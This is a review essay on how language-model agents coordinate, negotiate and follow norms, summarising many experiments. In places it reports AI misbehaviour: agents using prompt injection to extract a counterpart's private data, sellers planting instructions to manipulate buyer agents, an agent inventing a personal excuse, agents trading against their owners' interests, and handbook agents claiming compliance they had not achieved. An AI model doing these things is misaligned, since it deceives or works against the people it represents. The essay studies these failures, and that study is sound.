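| **Five rounds** | 5% | 0.53 |
| **Prompt to consider what others will do** | 5% | 0.59 |
| **Prompt to vary the timing** | 0% | 0.28 |
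| **Prompt with a rule about which fork to take first** | 0% | 0.73 |

The rule tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and whoever misses it has no fork, so the five can't all end up holding one each. One round of messages didn't help, probably because all the agents announced their plans at once and had no chance to adjust. Three rounds worked, but took four to five times as many model calls. The rule needed no messages and produced the most meals.

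The results partly support both sides, because agents solved the problem by talking, but a rule from the 1960s took less time and computation. Without messages, all five models tested deadlocked more often than players that chose at random, which deadlocked in 13 per cent of runs. Each set-up was run only 20 or 30 times, and zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested the different kinds of message and prompt only on the model that initially did worst.

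In *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing*, Lajili and Brahmi (2026) ran a similar test of the contract net, in which agents bid for tasks. They simulated groups of computers that process live data, such as heart readings, and must hand work to each other when overloaded. They compared the usual single round of bidding, a version with several rounds in which agents could revise their bids, and a third version in which a language model also helped write and interpret the bids. Ordinary code rejected any bid that a computer could not fulfil.

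| | One round | Several rounds | Several rounds with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed deadlines after a sudden rise in work** | 53% | 37% | 3% |
| **Messages in that test** | 92 | 184 | 276 |
| **Conflicts resolved among 20 agents** | 0% | 86% | 91% |

Extra rounds of bidding resolved most of the conflicts without a language model. The model made a much larger difference to missed deadlines, but it received warnings in ordinary language that the rule-based versions did not. Lajili and Brahmi acknowledge they can't tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the extra information. The model also added 84 seconds of reasoning to a five-minute test.

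Hasan and BusiReddyGari put the rule in the prompt and didn't test a lock that agents could not bypass, while Lajili and Brahmi didn't test free conversation. A fuller comparison would give the same model the same tasks and budget under three conditions: free conversation, a rule in the prompt, and a lock or contract net that software enforces. If the prompt worked as well as the lock, the agents had only lacked a good rule, and putting one in the prompt would be enough. If the lock worked better, the agents were failing to follow the rule they had been given. If free conversation did as well as both, the remaining reasons to use explicit protocols would be that they cost less or are easier for people to check.

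The comparison should also include tasks like those in CooperBench. A lock can stop two programmers from editing the same file at once, but they still need to discuss what values their code should use.

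## Do language-model agents bargain well without an explicit utility function?

A buyer and a seller each have something to hide, unlike two programmers adding features to the same software, who want the same result and can only gain by sharing their plans. Classical researchers expect LLM agents to bargain badly, because an agent that can't put numbers on its owner's preferences can't tell exactly when an offer is worse than walking away, or how much of one thing to give up for another. Others reply that fixed offers cover only the terms a designer thought of, and that agents who talk can find better ones. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also argue that agents could dramatically reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and buying, which would make it worth haggling over things that people now don't.

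The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an agent can have a utility function that nobody has written down. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices meet a few conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. One condition is that its preferences don't form a cycle. An agent that prefers a novel to a cookbook, the cookbook to an atlas, and the atlas to the novel might pay a dollar for each swap. After three swaps it would have its original book back and three dollars less. In practice, the important questions are whether a model's choices are consistent and whether they match what its owner wants.

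### Three ways to do badly

Suppose a seller values an item at 60 and a buyer values it at 100. If their agents fail to agree, they lose a joint gain of 40. If they agree on 98, the buyer gets only 2 of that 40. If they agree on 105, the buyer's agent has exceeded its owner's limit, and the buyer is worse off than with no deal. An agent can reach agreement often but still get a poor price or exceed its owner's limit, so a high rate of agreement means little on its own.

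Agents that negotiate over several issues can also agree on a deal that is worse for both than another possible deal. Suppose a landlord and a tenant are negotiating the rent and the moving date. Getting their way on the rent is worth 70 points to the landlord and 30 to the tenant, and getting their way on the date is worth 30 to the landlord and 70 to the tenant.

| Agreement | Landlord | Tenant |
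|---|---|---|
| **Meet halfway on both issues** | 50 | 50 |
| **Landlord sets the rent, tenant sets the date** | 70 | 70 |

Each side loses 20 points by meeting halfway, even though that looks fair. The second deal is both efficient and the Nash solution. An observer must know both sides' points to measure how far another deal falls short of it.

### Four markets for the same belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's system prompt. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the messaging service Slack without consulting the employees again.

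Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed or that only one of the all-Opus markets would count.

In the market that counted, the agents had no negotiation protocol and made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. One deal was for a free day with an employee's dog, which would not easily have fit a form with fields for item and price.

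The agents could reach deals in plain language, but they also had some numbers to work with, because their owners had named prices in the interviews. They lacked a fuller account of each person's preferences, such as how the value of a purchase depends on what the person already has. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he owned.

The two mixed markets show how much the model mattered.

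| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| **Deals completed per person** | About 2 more |
| **Price received for the same item** | $2.68 higher |
| **Price paid for the same item** | $2.45 lower |

These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Sellers' gains from higher prices came from buyers, so the price effects reflect how agents split the surplus. The extra deals may have increased the total surplus. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates could be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

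People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Anthropic also showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for statistical significance, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. People may also care more about which things they end up with than about two or three dollars. Still, someone whose agent does slightly worse on every purchase would have trouble discovering it, particularly outside an experiment, where they would never see what a better agent could have got.

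### What a short chat leaves out

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes. Their agents then traded the books on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books so Anthropic could score how well the agent represented them.

The agents' rankings of ten books matched their owners' on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The typical agent therefore ordered about 27 of the 45 pairs correctly, four or five more than by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, which may be fair. It concluded that the trading itself went well and that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the participants.

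This finding partly supports the classical side, since a utility function would contain the missing information. But the preferences were wrong on 39 per cent of pairs, so a classical agent working from them would often have pursued the wrong book too.

Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Project Deal had produced similar evidence about instructions. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive bargaining on sale prices, and buyers who asked for it didn't pay less.

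凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that agents instructed to be tough and unsparing did slightly better in the book swap. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their owners ranked lower, so that every agent could bring a book home. Colleagues might approve of this, but a customer paying for an agent might object, and similar cooperation among rival sellers could turn into price collusion.

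### Warm agents and dominant agents

Instructions made more difference in a competition run from MIT. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent. Participants could test and revise their prompts beforehand, which gave them more room to shape their agents' behavior than a sentence about style in an interview.

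The agents carried out about 120,000 negotiations in three scenarios. The first was the sale of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a candidate. These negotiations covered several issues, so agents could create value by conceding on what mattered less to them. The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed, the total value they created, how their counterparts felt about the negotiation, and how quickly they finished.

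A language model rated each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. In negotiations over several issues, including those that failed, warm agents created more value and earned more points for themselves, mainly because they reached agreement more often. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and warmth no longer had a significant effect on the value created. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they completed.

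The better style therefore depends on what happens when talks fail. Suppose a tough agent reaches a deal in 70 per cent of negotiations and earns 60 points per deal, while a warm agent reaches one in 90 per cent and earns 50.

| Value of walking away | Tough agent's average | Warm agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| **0 points** | 0.7 × 60 = 42 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 |
| **30 points** | 42 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 | 45 + 0.1 × 30 = 48 |

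The warm agent does better than the tough one if its owner has no alternative, but worse if a decent alternative is available. An agent told only to be friendly or to drive a hard bargain can't adjust for this unless it has some idea of what the alternative is worth.

The competition doesn't prove that adding warmth to a prompt would improve the agent's results. People who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways, and the analysis adjusted only for dominance. The comparison of completed deals is also weak because agents with different styles complete different sets of deals. A tough agent, for example, may close deals mostly with counterparts that concede easily.

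Some effective tactics had no equivalent in research on human negotiators. One was having the model reason step by step before replying. Another was prompt injection, in which an agent's message includes text that the other agent's model may treat as an instruction. The Chinese summary describes one case in which an agent used prompt injection to try to make its counterpart reveal private information. A classical agent that reads only a price field would ignore such a message.

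### The first offer wins

In most of these negotiations, an agent had one counterpart at a time. A shopper's agent also has to decide whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where invented customers look for Mexican food or a building contractor. A customer's agent searches for businesses, questions their agents in ordinary language, and can pay for the orders they propose. The customer's agent doesn't know the prices at first, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget.

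Under ideal search conditions, the strongest models came close to the best achievable total benefit for customers, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also had a severe bias towards the first proposal they received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from responding quickly as from making a better offer.

Vague preferences don't easily explain this failure. An agent told that its owner wants free parking can still buy from the first restaurant that replies, without checking whether the second is cheaper. A marketplace could set a deadline for proposals, as the contract net does, and withhold them all until it passes. It would also have to randomise their order in case the model favoured whichever it read first.

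Bansal and colleagues also examined sellers who tried to manipulate customers' agents, for instance with invented credentials or instructions planted in the sellers' messages. They found several models vulnerable, though some resisted much better than others.

### Staying within the owner's limits

An agent that can be persuaded to make a bad choice can also be persuaded to exceed its owner's limits. Anthropic reports that when an older Claude model ran a small shop in its office as an experiment, employees goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. In 2025, Shenzhe Zhu, Jiao Sun and colleagues simulated sales in which models represented both the customer and the shop, and found that some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

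Ordinary code can prevent the simplest of these mistakes. If a buyer's limit is 100, a program can refuse any payment above 100, however persuasive the seller is. This check requires one number per purchase rather than a full utility function. It wouldn't have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard, which was within budget.

Limits on what an agent may say are harder to enforce. In Project Deal, the agent arranging the day with the dog apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. It made this up, and Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person. Nobody was harmed, but if an agent selling a used car invented a detail about the car's condition, the owner could be liable for a false description.

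According to the Chinese summary, Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers serve their clients while reaching fair outcomes. The company is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user, and has explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. More frequent checks would catch mistakes, but they would also use up some of the time the agent is supposed to save.

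### Letting a solver choose the offers

Some designers use a program to calculate what to offer and a language model to word the offer. He He, Derek Chen and colleagues built an early version in 2018, in which one component chose an act, such as proposing a price of 50, and another put it into words. They found that their system negotiated more successfully than systems that learned strategy and wording together.

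In 2024, Tian Xia and colleagues had language models bargain over products with real prices taken from Amazon. The models were much worse as buyers than as sellers, and larger models were not reliably better at buying. When a short program set each of the buyer's offers and the model wrote only the message around it, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 27 to 89 per cent, and the buyers' profits rose about tenfold. Models were much weaker then, so a current model would probably gain less.

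Meta's Cicero (2022) used a far more elaborate solver to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private before all moving at once. A planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose moves for Cicero and its partners. A language model then wrote messages to fit that plan. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

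A solver also helps keep secrets. If the program holds the buyer's limit of 100 and gives the model only the next offer, prompt injection can't extract the limit from the model. The opponent can still learn something from the pattern of offers, as it can with any classical agent.

Diplomacy suits this design because the legal moves are known in advance and the rules define winning. A solver for household goods would have had no entry for a day with a dog, but the model could recognise the proposal as a new kind of deal and ask the owner what it was worth. The solver could then compare it with the other deals.

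### A comparison with known preferences

Project Deal and Project Swap used people's real preferences, but every agent was a language model. The MIT competition's scenarios had points that the organisers could count, but all the agents ran on one small model. A direct test of the disagreement would have several kinds of agent each negotiate with every other kind in the same scenarios, with points that the experimenters know.

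| Agent | What it knows about its owner |
|---|---|
| **Classical strategy** | The exact points |
| **Language model alone** | The exact points |
| **Language model alone** | A short interview with someone who has the points |
| **Classical strategy** | Points estimated from the same interview |
| **Language model with a solver** | Points estimated from the same interview |

If the agents in the first two rows did equally well, models would be at no disadvantage in the bargaining itself. If the model did much worse with an interview than with exact points, the problem would be finding out what owners want. Comparing the last three rows would show whether it helps to turn an interview into numbers, and whether conversation still helps once the numbers exist. MiCRO would be a sensible classical agent to include because it needs only a ranking of the deals.

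Much of the equipment for such an experiment exists. Microsoft's marketplace lets rule-based agents and language models use the same interface, and the competition that Aydoğan and colleagues describe could supply the scenarios. The experimenters would have to allow agreements outside the list and ask the owners to score them afterwards, because otherwise the experiment could not reveal the advantage that supporters claim for language models.

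## Do language-model agents recognise and follow norms?

Most norms are harder to enforce from outside than a spending limit, so a lot depends on how well the model itself can handle them. A new robot on the hospital floor might recognise that another robot, parked across the corridor, is breaking a rule. It might obey the same rule when its own prompt contains it. It might infer from the other robots' reactions an unwritten rule that everyone announces themselves at the pharmacy door. And it might notice before setting off that its own route breaks a rule. An agent can be good at one of these skills and bad at the rest, so researchers test them separately.

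### Judging what others do

In March 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues tested five models on stories about five familiar norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. They used six stories for each norm. In two, someone obeys the norm and either receives praise or doesn't. In three others, someone breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who let the offence pass. The researchers also turned each of the 30 stories into a four-panel comic, and asked the models eight questions about every story and comic, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

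| | Correct on text | Correct on images |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL** | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| **Average of all five** | 95.3% | 83.6% |

Bad drawings probably don't explain the whole gap. Two outside volunteers each answered the questions for one norm, and both matched the researchers' answers on about 96 per cent of the image questions. A robot that watches a corridor through a camera has a task closer to the one in the right-hand column than the one in the left.

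The models had the most trouble with the version in which a bystander scolds other bystanders. This is a metanorm, the kind of rule that sustained cooperation in Axelrod's simulation. Their median accuracy on this version was 75 per cent across text and images, compared with 96 per cent for ordinary violations. The overall averages hide some of this difficulty, because the correct answer to the question about punishing bystanders is "no" in five of the six versions, so a model that always says "no" gets those five right. Newer models would probably score higher, but the test is also easy, because it presents some of the best-known norms in short stories that GPT-4o itself wrote.

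Agents also have to distinguish real obligations from sentences that only sound like them, such as "you must try the soup". Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, gave models 445 everyday sentences that create no obligation. GPT-4o classed 2 per cent of them as expressing one. When the researchers added words such as "must" or "should", it classed 98 per cent that way. The added words affected people too, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how obligatory such sentences were, the average human rating rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

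Missing a duty may matter more for agents than seeing one where none exists. Among sentences that described a duty but contained no explicit word of obligation, GPT-4o recognised only 6 per cent. Company policies are full of such sentences, like "the night nurse holds the key to the drug cupboard", which an agent with this weakness could read as a description rather than a duty.

Part of the effect comes from the wording of the question. The researchers asked whether a sentence was "deontic", and a linguist might well say yes to almost anything containing "must". When they asked instead whether the sentence demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o almost never classified the everyday sentences that way, with or without "must", although some other models still did. The added words also made little difference in 110 stories about people who could not meet an obligation. The bias is fairly easy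 to reduce. Four worked examples and an instruction to explain the reasoning cut the models' average rate of false obligations from 88 to 28 per cent.

### Keeping to a company's policy

The usual test of obedience gives an agent a service job and a written policy to follow. Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, started these tests in 2024 with τ-bench, where agents help simulated customers of an airline or a shop. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in its successor, τ²-bench, some tasks require the agent to refuse a request and others to carry one out correctly. The agent passes only if the simulated company's database ends up in the right state and the conversation meets written conditions.

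The best models now pass more than 80 per cent of these tasks at the first try, but the policies are only a few pages long. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) makes the job harder by giving the agent a bank's knowledge base of about 700 linked documents. The average task needs information from 18.6 of them, according to *τ-knowledge*, Sierra's web page about the test. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to find both policies, realise that the order of the two requests matters, and later reject a customer claim that contradicts the policy.

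| | Passed on a single try | Passed on all of four tries |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2, the best model in March 2026** | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| **GPT-5.5, the best in Sierra's later tests** | 37.4% | 20.6% |

The right-hand column matters most to a bank, since its customers will bring the same problem repeatedly. GPT-5.5 passes 37.4 per cent of single tries. If every task were equally hard and every try independent, it would pass four in a row only 2 per cent of the time. It actually does so 20.6 per cent of the time, which means that it nearly always gets some tasks right and nearly always gets many others wrong. Dividing the four-try rate by the single-try rate gives the chance that three more successes follow a first one, which rose from 36 to 55 per cent. The comparison is a little rough, because the later tests let each model choose its own search method.

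Scores have risen since. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a separate run of the same test, with 51.3 per cent. If its successes were as repeatable as GPT-5.5's, it would pass about 28 per cent of the tasks four times in a row.

Finding the policy is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents in March, the best result was still about 40 per cent. Many agents did what the policy required but also took actions nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card.

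*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The rules changed for each of the 65 tasks, so an agent relying on a handbook it remembered would go wrong. In one task, a university employee asks the agent to schedule exit interviews. The agent has to combine a 41-page manual with later amendments from the manual's author and find free slots in a calendar of 283 events. It passes only if the calendar ends up with exactly 286 events and the mailbox is untouched. Ordinary code checks an average of 12.7 such conditions per task, and more than a quarter of them cover actions the agent must not take.

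The researchers ran each task four times per model and averaged the results. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting every condition in 36.2 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 led the newer results on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, from late November 2026, with 52.3 per cent.

These scores are lower than they would be under less strict marking, because an agent fails a task if it misses any one condition. An agent that met each condition 95 per cent of the time, independently, would meet all of them in about 52 per cent of tasks. In the original test, allowing one failed condition roughly doubled the leaders' scores. Panavas and colleagues defend strict marking by arguing that a workflow with one broken control has failed. I agree when the failure is an unauthorised dismissal, but the standard is rather harsh when it is a badly worded subject line.

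The reported failures are more worrying than the totals. Agents followed a plausible email even though the handbook gave its sender no authority to make the request. They carried out a required check and then acted against its result. They lost track of the details of rules over long tasks and reported that they had complied when they hadn't.

### Rules that mean stopping

Some norms are much harder for agents to follow than others. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects that have rules about AI. Some of these rules add a step, such as disclosing that an AI wrote the code. Others require the agent to refuse the job or hand it over to a person.

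| Rule | With no reminder | With the rule quoted to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclose the use of AI** | 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 40% for GPT-5.5 | 77% and 76% |
| **Refuse** | 0% for all four agents | 10% for GPT-5.5, 0% for the other three |
| **Hand over to a person** | 0% for all four | 0% for all four |

Ignorance explains some of this, since the agents opened the file containing the policy in only 12 of 347 runs. It can't explain why quoting a ban word for word had almost no effect. My best guess is that training is the cause, because developers reward coding agents for finished work, and an agent can finish after taking an extra step but not if it refuses the task. Customer service agents do pass tests that include refusals, but there the policy comes from the agent's employer and the request from a customer, whereas a coding agent has to refuse its own user for the benefit of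 people it doesn't work for.

### Learning a norm nobody states

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent can learn a norm from how a group treats it. They used 48 arbitrary norms so that models couldn't already know them from training. Some concerned form, such as including a musical note or writing exactly three paragraphs. Others used invented words. One group began every message with "gramblix", and another wrote "drendal" instead of "and".

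The experiment worked like this:

1. Two members of the group, both running GPT-5 Nano, know the norm and follow it. A newcomer running Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, does not know it.
2. All three answer a difficult multiple-choice question and then revise their answers over several rounds of debate.
3. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the members share their answers and reasoning with it. If not, they send only "No response."
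4. The group goes through 50 questions. The newcomer starts by watching and takes part more and more often.

The newcomer had a good reason to learn the norm, because it answered more questions correctly when it could read the members' reasoning. Wynn and colleagues first gave it only a memory of the last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, didn't solve the problem.

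They then added a "normative module", a second model that edits the newcomer's message before the group sees it. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to resemble the members' messages, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** writes down what the norm seems to be and then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares messages that the group accepted with messages it rejected.
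- **Theory of Mind** also estimates what each member believes the norm to be.

The modules helped, but unevenly. With Gemma 4 31B running the module, the newcomer followed the norm 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit had the highest average, at 61 per cent. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent with Gemma but 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen, probably because one wrong description of the norm spoils every message that follows.

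Success also depended on the type of norm. Modules followed norms that required small additions, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, 61 per cent of the time, but norms that required exact word counts only 17 per cent of the time. Qwen with Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time. An agent that had understood the rule "begin with the group's word" should do about equally well with either word.

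### Copying the habits along with the norm

In a second experiment, the members also had personal habits that the group didn't enforce. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the members' habits were to include a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module correctly listed the lightning bolt as a requirement, but it also listed the three habits. Modules that followed the norm better generally copied more habits. The modules that took rejections into account copied somewhat less.

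Imitating everything is a reasonable strategy when copying has no downside, because the agent gets admitted without having to find out which part mattered. To give copying a downside, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the modules mostly kept copying, ran out of space, and did worse at both following the norm and answering the questions. With Gemma 4 31B, both scores fell by more than half.

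An agent can tell a norm from a habit by leaving a behaviour out and seeing what happens. If a newcomer had been admitted while copying four candidate norms, only one of them real, it would need at most three more messages to find the real one. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems reason in roughly this way. Their own modules couldn't plan such trials because a fixed schedule set when the newcomer watched and when it spoke.

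Other design details also make the results worse than a well-built agent might achieve. The newcomer was prompted to restore dialogue if others wouldn't engage, but was never told that the group might have a rule, while three of the four modules were given that hint. No frontier model ran a module, so nobody knows how well one would do if told to look for a hidden norm. The Contrastive module's editing prompt specified plain text without special characters, although a third of the norms required a symbol or an emoji. I therefore see the copying as a real weakness of these modules, but I consider it unproven that current models in general lack this ability.

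### Correcting oneself

An agent that checks its own draft can also make a right answer wrong. Suppose an agent gets 90 out of 100 answers right. Its review fixes four of the ten wrong answers but spoils 5 per cent of the right ones, leaving 90 − 4.5 + 4 = 89.5 right, slightly fewer than before. If an external check identifies the wrong answers, the agent revises only those, still fixes four, and gets 94 right.

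In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had GPT-4 review its own answers to school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 89 per cent after two rounds. Models improved when the researchers told them which answers were wrong. Earlier studies had often supplied this information without emphasising it, which made self-correction look better than it was.

In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trained a model to correct its own mathematics by rewarding it for improving on its first attempt. A second attempt lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent before this training, but raised it from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent afterwards. Reasoning models now do much of this checking before they answer, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to what they can do with a proof or a program.

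The evidence about norms is thinner and less encouraging. In the handbook tests, some agents ran the right check and then ignored the result, so better checking alone would not have helped them. Others wrongly assured their user that they had complied. Some coding agents never opened the policy, so they had nothing to check their work against, and most of those that read it did so only after feedback had named the clause they had broken. Asking a model to reason harder isn't enough either. Park and colleagues found that models often justified a false obligation by pointing out that the sentence contained "must", and that they did better when they also had examples.

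Outside feedback helps only if it is correct. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) measures how often agents that had followed a rule kept following it after someone pushed back. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate ranged from 13 to 100 per cent, depending on the tactic and the setting. To a model, a customer who insists that the rule doesn't apply looks much like a supervisor who has spotted a mistake. Corrections should therefore come from a source the customer doesn't control, such as the order record.

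### Norms that the experimenter put there

In all the tests so far, researchers chose the norm. This is fine for testing whether agents follow a company policy, because companies choose their policies too. But Anagnou and Salge object to using such experiments to support claims about the norms that language models have or would form among themselves.

According to one argument, a group can keep up a norm only if its members have something at stake that the others can affect. In most experiments with groups of language models, the prompt supplies this stake by telling the agents to collect as many points as possible and explaining how to earn them. Older mathematical models already predict what agents with those payoffs will do. The experiments show that language models can play the game, but not what they would treat as important without the points.

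The same objection applies to *Reading the Room*. Wynn and colleagues chose the norm, instructed the members to enforce it and gave the newcomer a reason to want admission. This is a sensible way to study learning, but it can't show whether agents would ever exclude a newcomer over a missing "gramblix" without being told to.

A model can also appear to follow a norm in a test when no group is there to maintain one. Anagnou and Salge discuss a version of a famous conformity experiment in which the prompt lists several participants who all give the same wrong answer. Models often give up their own correct answer and agree. But the other participants are only lines of text, so they can't react to the model's answer or maintain a norm. The model has picked up the habit from people, who had reasons to care what others thought of them.

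Real norms might still develop from this habit. In another study, six models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Although they were promised no points for agreeing, five of them conformed more when the situation gave them social reasons to, such as when the ballot carried their name or the vote would count in a performance review.

Anagnou and Salge admit that experiments on people also specify payoffs. But researchers know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory, and very little about what guides language models there. A purchasing agent might have instructions to "get a good deal" and also a trained tendency to help the supplier's agent, with no score for either. The norms that develop among many such agents will depend partly on which has the stronger effect on their behaviour, and a game with points can't show that.

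Researchers could run the same situation twice, once with explicit payoffs and once with an open instruction, and compare models before and after fine-tuning. They could also replay the logs of a working system with the channels through which agents reward or punish each other cut. If a pattern disappears, the agents' reactions were keeping it in place. In all these tests, researchers should record what agents do and give little weight to what they say, because a language model can apologise for breaking a rule, promise to change, and then break it again.

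## Can norms be left to form by themselves?

A designer might hope to let agents settle their own norms as they interact, instead of choosing norms and enforcing them. This would help when nobody knows in advance what the agents will need to agree on, or when no single owner can instruct all of them. Shoham and Tennenholtz left this possibility open in their 1995 work on traffic laws for robots and gave a partial answer in 1997.

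### Repeating what has paid best

In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) imagine factory robots that have to assemble a new kind of part. Either of two widgets will attach it, but if two robots use different widgets, joining their parts requires an expensive conversion. The widgets came onto the market after the robots were built, so the designer couldn't have told the robots which one to use and could only have given them a general rule for choosing between options by their results.

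One rule for choosing between two options is called highest cumulative reward. Agents repeatedly meet in random pairs, and each gains a point if they make the same choice and loses a point if they don't. Each agent adds up its points for each option over a fixed number of recent meetings, and switches if the other option has the higher total. Suppose a robot has used widget A five times, matching its partner twice and clashing three times, and has never used widget B. Its total is −1 for A and 0 for B, so it switches to B. It doesn't need to know what the rest of the group is doing.

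Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that if every agent follows this rule and has a long enough memory, the group will almost certainly reach a convention eventually and never leave it. They also proved that no rule based only on an agent's own experience can guarantee a convention among *n* agents in fewer than roughly *n* log *n* meetings, or a few hundred for 100 agents. In about three-quarters of simulation trials with 100 agents, more than 85 per cent of the agents agreed after 800 meetings. The share of trials reaching that level rose to 82 per cent when agents cleared their memory each time they switched, probably because old results reflected a group that had since changed.

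The proof also covers a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game the rival courier robots face. Two cooperators gain 1 each, two defectors lose 2 each, and a lone defector gains 3 while its partner loses 3. Agents that follow the rule all end up cooperating, but this took so long in practice that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered the rule useless for most applications of this kind. The result also depends on agents never thinking ahead. Once everyone cooperates, each agent's total for cooperating keeps growing, so no agent tries defecting and discovers that it would gain 3. An LLM agent that has read the payoffs can work out before its first move that defecting against a cooperator gains 3.

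### Language models agree on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether language models also form conventions. In its version of the "naming game", a program repeatedly picks two of 24 copies of a model at random, and each copy chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy sees the results of its last five games, but nobody tells it that it belongs to a group.

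With each of the four models, which date from 2023 and 2024, groups of agents came to agree on a single letter. Groups using three of the models agreed within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The letters did not win equally often, even when single agents had no preference between them. With only Q and M to choose from, agents running Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third game they picked it 56.3 per cent of the time. The difference came from how they read their own history. Consider two agents that have each failed twice:

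| First game | Second game | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q 45% of the time |
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M 85% of the time |

The two histories are identical except that the letters are swapped, so an agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage in both rows. Each agent that leans towards M makes M a safer choice for its next partner, so the bias grows. A developer who tested one agent at a time, with no history, would miss it.

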